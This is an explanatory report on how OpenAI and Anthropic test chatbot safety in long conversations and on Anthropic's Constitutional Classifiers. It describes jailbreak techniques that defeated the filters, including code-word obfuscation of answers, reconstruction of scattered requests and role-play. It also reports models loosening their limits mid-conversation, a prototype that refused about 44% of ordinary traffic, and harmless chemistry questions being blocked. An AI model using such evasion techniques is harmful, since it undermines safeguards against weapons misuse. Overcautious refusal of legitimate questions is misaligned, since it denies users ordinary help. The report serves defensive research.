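The first two gains look so large partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement. They judged 39% fewer of its answers undesirable in conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, 42% fewer for emotional reliance and 52% fewer for self-harm. They agreed on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

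None of these figures isolates the effect of length. To measure that effect, OpenAI assembled a set of long conversations based on real situations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. The announcement also includes a chart of responses to requests for self-harm instructions. As Aigazine describes it, the August model became less safe as chats got longer, while the October model stayed near 100%.

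This is the clearest published evidence that the problem was real and that retraining reduced it. But it covers only one kind of request, and OpenAI's written account does not give the number of messages in the longest conversations.

### Safety notes that carry over between chats

Training a model to behave well within one chat does not help if the user starts another. Someone might describe suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask a question on Tuesday that seems harmless without Monday's chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes two changes:

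- OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation and to interpret later requests in light of them.
- A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

A summary may help in long chats as well as new ones, because the model gets the important facts in a few lines instead of finding them among thousands of words.

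OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It reports respective gains of 39% and 52% across separate chats with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was the default model at the time.

OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most two-thirds, since a higher one would have risen above 100%. Before these changes, ChatGPT would then have failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these deliberately difficult long conversations about self-harm. The October result of over 95% came from a different set of conversations and did not mean that OpenAI had solved the problem.

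The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect several later chats. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries do little to worsen answers for other users.

### OpenAI's tests with simulated users

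OpenAI also tests its models against a simulated user, a program that responds to what the model writes and tries to draw out a bad answer. Graders check every reply the model gives, and the score is the share that do not break policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update to ChatGPT, gives these scores:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
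| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The June update greatly reduced unsafe replies about self-harm in simulated conversations, but GPT-5.6 Sol then lost about half of that gain. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the new model on real users, and said it would investigate why the two results disagreed. The simulation may overstate the problem, or the checks on real conversations may miss some failures, which are rare and hard to detect.

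The reasoning models have had similar reversals. In the July system card, OpenAI gives self-harm scores of 97.7% for GPT-5.4, 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model evidently does not automatically behave as well in long conversations as its predecessor, so developers have to test for this with each release.

These scores also cast some doubt on the router. The reasoning version of GPT-5.5 scored about ten points lower on self-harm than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate reports, but it doesn't support the assumption that a reasoning model is safer in a long conversation about self-harm.

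OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Astra also did better on every set of tests involving conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran these tests both with and without safety information from earlier conversations.

### Anthropic's multi-turn tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user's personality, goals and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user and tries to gradually steer the conversation towards harm. For influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts, there are 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each.

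Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout, which is a much stricter standard than OpenAI's. If 90.1% of a model's replies are safe, a conversation with 20 replies contains about two unsafe ones on average. If failures fell at random, only about 12% of such conversations would have no unsafe replies. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make that share higher. Even so, a 90% score from OpenAI and a 60% score from Anthropic do not show that OpenAI's model is safer.

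Anthropic ran the tests with no system prompt, as a company building its own product might use the model, and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. Both runs left out the extra safeguards that it uses in production, such as the classifiers around Fable 5.1. The table also includes the results for single harmful or risky requests without a system prompt:

| Topic | Single requests, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai prompt |
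|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

Each topic has its own grading rules, so Anthropic advises against comparing topics. Some of the drop from 99.3% to 60% occurs because every extra reply is another chance to fail. But with a 0.7% risk of failure per reply, about 87% of conversations with 20 replies would still have no failures. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as harder scenarios, stricter grading, pressure from the simulated user or the growing length of the conversation. The test does not separate these causes.

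The claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in general, especially those about suicide and self-harm, child safety and biological weapons. It made no clear difference on elections. The gain on self-harm is unlikely to be due to chance, because the prompt also raised Claude Opus 5's score from 69% to 90% and Claude Fable 5's from 58% to 100%. Refusals of harmless single requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

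Part of the improvement comes from instructions that Anthropic added to its prompt to correct known faults. For example, the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it, so Anthropic added an instruction against this before launch. Developers who use the model without Anthropic's prompt do not get these instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

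The instructions may also become less effective as a conversation grows. A system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, and the SafeEnd experiments found that this was the least effective place for a refusal example. Anthropic did not report whether its prompt works as well late in a conversation as early on.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. The second problem closely resembles the failure OpenAI described a year earlier. In one election test, the user repeatedly reframed a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing to write the list, but in its refusals it explained how to make one. Reviewers did not find these problems widespread, but Anthropic lists holding to a judgment over a long conversation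 as an area for improvement.

### Parental controls and rules for teenagers

In September 2025, OpenAI also announced parental controls for users aged 13 and over. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, turn off memory and chat history, and get a notification when the system detects acute distress. Age-appropriate rules for the model's behaviour are on by default.

A notification brings in another person, so it can help even if the model's own replies have become less safe. But it works only if the system detects the distress and the family has linked its accounts. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions, which is OpenAI's only measure meant to shorten the conversation.

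OpenAI applies stricter rules when it believes a user is under 18, including on sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The model should not take part in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first separate scores for these rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm but 80.8% on eating disorders. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 63.5% on eating disorders, but OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the models, so the gain is uncertain. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on all six topics. It does not break these scores down by conversation length.

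### What the tests show about length

Neither company states how many turns its simulated conversations contain. Someone who exchanges 20 messages a day with a chatbot for three months would exchange about 1,800 in total. A 20-message test would cover roughly 1% of them, so a good score would be weak evidence about the rest.

Even a much longer test would not necessarily measure the effect of length. In most of these tests, the simulated user applies more pressure as the conversation continues, so the pressure could be what causes a late failure. A cleaner experiment would put the same final request after 10, 100 and 1,000 ordinary messages and compare the answers. Kim and colleagues came close to this when they found that long runs of harmless dialogues weakened refusals, but they used a small model. The October 2025 chart is more relevant to ChatGPT, though it may mix the effects of length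 and pressure.

### Other harms, other inputs and new attackers

The companies' simulated users vary their wording and react to the model, so good scores are evidence that the training still works when users reword their requests. Protection varies more across kinds of harm. In long chats, OpenAI's May 2026 training helped about three times as much with self-harm as with harm to others, and Anthropic's system prompt did not help with elections. OpenAI originally limited the safety summaries to self-harm and harm to others. In a later account of its work on Astra, OpenAI says it has also improved how its cybersecurity safeguards use context from earlier conversations.

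None of the published results covers long spoken conversations or conversations in which the user shares many images.

The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra. As with GPT-5.6, OpenAI used attackers that adapt over several turns. If an attacker gets ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. The result is evidence of a more general defence against deliberate attacks over several turns. It is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a person in distress, who may never ask for anything that looks like an attack.

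## Constitutional Classifiers in 2025: filtering inputs and outputs at Anthropic

OpenAI's retraining for long conversations changed the model itself, and a later model lost part of the gain. In 2025 Anthropic added separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop universal jailbreaks, because someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed answers to many questions. The classifiers stopped most attacks in tests, but Anthropic's first deployment covered only biological weapons.

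### Training from a written list

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics included making and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed topics included school chemistry and cooking. Anthropic turned the list into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions on all the topics, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
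2. Anthropic removed examples in which the model had refused.
3. It made varied copies of the rest by translating them, rewording them, putting them into the form of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes.
4. It trained the classifiers on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Adding harmless examples generated from the list of allowed topics improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. These examples help because a developer has to set the classifier's threshold high enough to keep false positives rare. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the threshold has to go up, and more attacks get through.

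A developer can cover a new harm by changing the list and repeating the steps, without first collecting attacks on the new subject. The changes in step 3, such as translation and role-play, can be reused because they can disguise a request on any subject. Anthropic wrote different lists for its first prototype, for a later version and for Claude Opus 4. However, each list required new training, and a classifier covers only the harms on its list.

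### Checking the question and the answer

The input classifier reads everything the user sends and can block it before the model answers. Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to make the model answer in a private code. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it may miss harmful instructions disguised as a plum cake recipe.

After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given what the model has written so far. Suppose plum recipes counted as harmful and the system stopped any answer that scored above 90%. An answer that begins with the history of plums might score 2%, rise to 40% when it mentions butter and sugar, and reach 95% when it gives the quantities, at which point the system would stop it. Users can read a harmless answer as it appears because the classifier checks it while the model is writing.

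In training, the prediction at each token was:

p<sub>t</sub> = (1 − ω) × s<sub>t</sub> + ω × max(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>)

- s<sub>t</sub> is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, at token t.
- p<sub>t</sub> is the prediction that training compares with the correct label for the whole answer.
- ω (omega) is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Early in training, every score gets its own correction, which keeps learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches deployment, where a later low score cannot bring back an answer the system has already stopped. The classifier therefore learns to avoid even brief false alarms.

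A user may still see harmful information before the system stops an answer. Sharma and colleagues cut answers off at the point where the classifier would have stopped them and had a language model judge the text before the cut. In about 1.2% of attacks, that text contained harmful information.

### Human attacks on the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Anthropic explained the system's design to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers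 had passed and let them try again once.

Anthropic judged each answer by counting how many key details it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer with at least half as much detail counted as a success. No submitted jailbreak reached this level on all ten questions. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no single jailbreak worked on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their jailbreaks.

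Sharma and colleagues argue that even these figures overstate the harm, because the most successful attacks mainly exploited the grading. Some participants replaced a dangerous question with a vague, innocent one and got general chemistry information that contained the right keywords. Others asked for very long answers, which were likely to include more of the keywords.

One submission seemed universal, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, though a real attacker could have used the same error.

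The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both reduced it to 0.5%. The first two figures are low probably because participants had changed many questions so much that they no longer asked for the forbidden information.

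The prototype had a serious flaw. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product.

### A more practical version

Anthropic then built a second system with a longer list of allowed topics, more training data and a smaller underlying model. It tested this system on 5,681 computer-generated attacks that sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons and used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers, and no single technique worked on all ten questions.

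The two systems are easy to confuse, because the same paper reports both:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model used to build the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main test | 183 active human attackers | Computer-generated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded |
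| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computation | High, no figure given | 23.7% |

The system with only 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals faced a fixed set of attacks in an automated test. The evidence therefore does not show that it withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. Anthropic also set the classifiers' thresholds partly by how well they caught attacks in its jailbreak dataset, which may have lowered the measured jailbreak success rate of 4.4%.

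Anthropic used the improved methods to build another system for the prototype's topics, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. This system resisted the sampled human attacks better than the prototype did, but the attackers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype.

The 0.38-point increase represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The effect on people who ask about chemistry was clearer. In a sample of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes but cost more to run.

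### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All of them passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who failed it.

For five days nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them on the last two days. The team's jailbreak was universal. Anthropic considered another participant's jailbreak borderline universal because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some other questions. The other two participants used methods that did not count as universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

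The successful attacks included coded answers, role-play and innocent words in place of dangerous ones. Coded answers are a direct way to evade an output classifier, and the input classifier evidently did not block every request for them.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally fix weaknesses as it found them.

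Even with this help, the winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The answers they obtained tended to contain fewer details than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, passing answers scored 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the unguarded model, although the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on the second question. Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so a more persistent attacker might have obtained more detail.

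### Why Anthropic looked for universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced the prototype's results, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a jailbreak that only partly succeeds might be much less useful than one that fully succeeds. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, and a novice with full instructions completes each step 95% of the time. The chance of completing all 50 is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 7.7%. Now suppose that, with the classifiers in place, the novice gets full instructions for 60% of the steps and partial instructions, which work half the time, for the rest. The chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about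 0.0002%.

The model shows why small losses of detail can matter in a long project. However, the novice in the model gets only one attempt at each step, while a real person could notice a mistake and ask again. The model also does not apply to harms that need only one good answer. Willison's objection is therefore stronger for a short task, such as writing a convincing scam message, than for the weapons projects Anthropic had in mind.

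### Deployment with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with a new model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were part of AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could not rule it out. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

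These classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives. It acknowledged that they might be easier to get past as a result. Before the release, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, and the system blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting attacks. It also blocked 98.3% of the attacks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier human testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system.

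Anthropic expected some attacks to get past the classifiers, but predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. It therefore offered up to $26,000 for reports of new ones, hired companies to look for them on public forums and black markets, and planned to retrain the classifiers when it found any. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

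An experiment with 24 novices tested how much an attacker might gain from a successful jailbreak. They planned how to obtain a dangerous virus, using either the internet alone, an unguarded model, or a guarded model with a jailbreak an expert had found. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the one with only the internet, even though it had an extra day. This suggests that a jailbreak can get past the filters and still produce poor advice. But each group had only eight people, and Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might preserve more of the model's ability.

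By February 2026, Anthropic had changed the classifiers repeatedly, running a separate bug bounty before each significant change. It had raised the top reward to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month were trying to win a reward. Anthropic had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards because the results were not useful enough to act on.

### Images and long prompts

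Anthropic published little evidence on image attacks. Some people who attacked the prototype put text in images, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how often this worked, and they describe no image attacks in the automated test. Anthropic's report on the Claude Opus 4 safeguards has no separate results for image attacks either. The closest evidence comes from a virology test that includes pictures, on which the system blocked 72.3% of the questions or the model's answers to them. These questions were not jailbreaks, and Anthropic does not specify whether the classifiers saw the pictures.

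Anthropic covered long prompts somewhat better. The prototype's training data included long attacks written by a language model, and none of the successful human attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. Anthropic also drew on many-shot jailbreaking when it built the automated test. But it left the model-written long attacks out of the later version's training data because the harmless examples that came with them were too similar to forbidden content. It published no success rates by prompt length for any version.

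The output classifier should help with both kinds of attack, because it reads only the answer. Detection is harder for the input classifier because it must find the harmful request, and *LongGuard* showed that harmless text can hide such a request from many filters. Long inputs are also common in ordinary use. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens.

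### Harms outside the list

A filter for biological weapons leaves nearly every other harm to safety training. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the model on plainly harmful requests about many subjects, including cyberattacks, hate and self-harm. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer about biology, but the overall share of harmless answers rose only from 98.43% to 98.76%, so about four-fifths of the harmful answers remained. These requests were simple, and jailbreaks would probably have produced many more harmful answers. In the automated chemical-weapons test, safety training alone had stopped only 14% of attacks on an earlier model.

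Anthropic had already said that the narrow focus was deliberate. It intended the new measures to address long weapons projects, not unrelated harms, jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or single facts that anyone can look up. It put biology first because one release of a pathogen could start a pandemic. It believed that comparable damage would take many chemical attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. Anthropic also argued that a narrow filter gives fewer people a reason to look for jailbreaks.

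This is a good reason to start with biology, and the false positives in chemistry show that covering each new subject means flagging more harmless requests. But it does not make the other harms less serious, and classifiers for biology do not block requests for help with a cyberattack.

### New attacks and attackers who adapt

The classifiers did well against new wording and disguises. The automated test used unfamiliar techniques, so it is much better evidence than a high score on familiar jailbreaks, although Anthropic designed both the attacks and the defence.

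Anthropic also let people adapt their attacks to the system, which few of the developers discussed so far had done on this scale. The public challenge showed that a skilled attacker could find a universal jailbreak within a week. To test how quickly a developer could respond, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier human testing into an older and a newer half. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days.

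The retraining also raised false positives on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The newer attacks came from the same programme as the older ones, and the attackers had no chance to respond to the retrained classifier. A new kind of attack could take much longer to fix. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers.

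Outside testing suggests that safeguards can make attacks take much more effort without preventing them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

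## Constitutional Classifiers++ in 2025: judging the whole exchange

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked a user's input and the model's answer separately, and attackers learned to exploit that separation. During 2025 Anthropic rebuilt the system around a classifier that reads both together, then reduced the computation it needed. The final version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model and refuses about one request in 2,000. People offered rewards for breaking it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. That is a good result, but the counts of serious weaknesses are too small to show that this version is safer than earlier ones.

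### Two ways past the separate filters

Anthropic reported that further testing of the first system revealed two broad kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, spreads them through a longer input, and asks the model to reassemble them. For example, a user might scatter the words of a harmful question through a long computer program. Because no single passage contains the request, an input filter has little to detect.

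In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by writing "pebble" instead of "plum" and "cupboard" instead of "oven". If a filter checks only the answer, all it has to go on is text about warming pebbles in a cupboard. Anyone who has also read the question can immediately tell that the text is about warming plums in an oven.

Such attacks also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. A simple correction for guessing lowers the three scores to about 66%, 32% and 10%.

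This loss matters most in a long weapons project, which needs many correct answers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic is less confident that its safeguards reduce the risk when an attacker needs only a single session. The loss also varied widely between jailbreaks, so attackers may find new ones that cause a smaller loss.

### One classifier for the question and the answer

Anthropic first replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together and still checks the answer as the model writes it. In the plum example, the classifier can connect the word "pebbles" in the answer with the instruction to rename plums.

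People attacking the new system found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the separate filters, which already used a lot.

An exchange classifier cannot connect separate conversations. It may miss a harmful request that a user splits across two chats, because each exchange can look harmless on its own. Anthropic is working on a different system that investigates patterns across many users and conversations, starting with cyberattacks, and aims to finish it by January 2027.

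### A first stage that escalates instead of refusing

To reduce compute, Anthropic used a cascade of two classifiers. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them.

The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only adds some computation, which the user does not notice. In Anthropic's final system, the first stage escalates about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the system refuses 0.05%. If the first stage refused every exchange it escalates, users would see about 110 times as many refusals.

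The cascade used 27.8% as much computation as the separate filters had. Some of the saving came from changes Anthropic made at the same time, when it updated the classifiers and ran them more efficiently.

An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so a cascade depends heavily on how sensitive its first stage is. In Google's cascade for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues also let the cheap first stage block a prompt by itself when its confidence score was high enough, which saves money but turns some of its false alarms into refusals. Anthropic's first stage can only clear an exchange or pass it to the second stage.

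### A linear probe on the model's activations

Anthropic's last change was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, which is much cheaper. Like Google's probes for Gemini, it reads the activations, the numbers that the model computes at every token anyway. It turns them into a score:

z<sub>t</sub> = w · a<sub>t</sub> + b

- a<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, from every layer of the model.
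- w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
- b is a constant that moves all the scores up or down.
- z<sub>t</sub> is the score. The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns it into a probability of harm, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

This takes very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

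The scores can jump at a single word, so in training the probe uses the average of the last 16:

s<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16

Suppose the word "plum" scores 20 in a gardening article and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The average is (20 − 30)/16, or about −0.6, so the word alone does not trigger an alarm. A recipe that scores 3 at every token would average 3. Windows much shorter or longer than about 16 tokens worked less well, presumably because a single spike can dominate a short window and a long one dilutes a brief harmful passage. In use, the system keeps a running average that gradually gives older scores less weight, so it has to store only one number.

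### Why a harmless beginning should not count against the probe

The probe has to judge an answer before the model finishes it, but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same history of plums, then one gives the forbidden recipe and is labelled "harmful", while the other discusses gardening and is labelled "harmless". With ordinary training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, because half of the answers that begin this way have that label. But the opening is harmless, and the user should be able to read it.

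Anthropic solved this by giving the tokens different weights in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = sum of v<sub>t</sub> × error<sub>t</sub>, where v<sub>t</sub> = exp(s<sub>t</sub>) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens

Here error<sub>t</sub> measures how far the probe's estimate at token t is from the label, and exp(s) means e<sup>s</sup>. Tokens with higher probe scores count more.

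Suppose the averaged score is −4 during the history of plums and 3 when the recipe gives its quantities. A token among the quantities counts e<sup>7</sup>, or about 1,100, times as much as a token in the history. The probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it flags the recipe.

In the gardening answer, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If one passage scores 3, it gets nearly all the weight, and training lowers its score because the label is "harmless". This suits a live filter, since one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of a good answer.

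Combining averaging and weighting worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than the training rule from Anthropic's first system, which by the end of training counted only the highest score so far.

### How well the probe worked

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get dangerous information about weapons. No classifier had been trained on any of these people's exchanges. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that none could do well just by refusing more.

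The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The probe did better than an extra-small text classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model. It did worse when it used fewer layers.

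The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this happens because biologists use many of the same terms as people asking for dangerous help, and a few such terms can dominate a probe's decision. Averaging over 16 tokens removes the effect of one isolated word, but a harmless sentence can contain several technical terms. The paper proposes training probes to look for evidence in several parts of a text.

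Anthropic's answer was to combine the probe with a text classifier. When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system combines the scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65. If the classifier's score is −3 instead, the combined score is −0.25. With a limit of zero, the system would block the first exchange and allow the second, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

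On the recorded attacks, the probe and the classifier together performed better than a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute. The text classifiers tended to make similar mistakes, and the probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of classifier, even when one is slightly better than the other.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over the model's activations than over its answers. Google's results only partly support this. Kramár and colleagues used known jailbreaks to disguise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their chosen probe missed 2.4% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Google's probe read only one layer of the model, so Anthropic's may be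 harder to fool.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. The table compares Anthropic's later implementation of the original design, which used separate filters, with the three versions that judge the whole exchange. The ranges in the fourth row are calculated from the counts.

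| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 95% range for that rate | 0.010–0.032 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.0001–0.028 |
| Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
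| Requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needed on its own. Developers are much more likely to keep a safeguard running on all their traffic when it uses so little computation.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first published version to 0.05%. Compared with the separate filters in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions just before it. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure counts all refusals, so some may have been correct.

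### How certain the safety gain is

With so few successful attacks, luck has a large effect on the results. The ranges in the table cover the underlying rates that fit each count reasonably well. They are exact 95% intervals for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The ranges for the final system and the separate filters overlap from 0.010 to 0.028.

Two systems can differ even if their ranges overlap, so it helps to compare the counts directly. If both systems were equally easy to break, the 14 vulnerabilities would be spread randomly across the 893,000 attempts. The chance of at most one being in the final system's 198,000 attempts would be about 15%, which is too high to rule out luck.

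The evidence for judging the whole exchange is better. The three systems that do this had a total of eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no safer than the separate filters, the chance of a result at least this good would be between 4% and 5%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but one person may make thousands of similar attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

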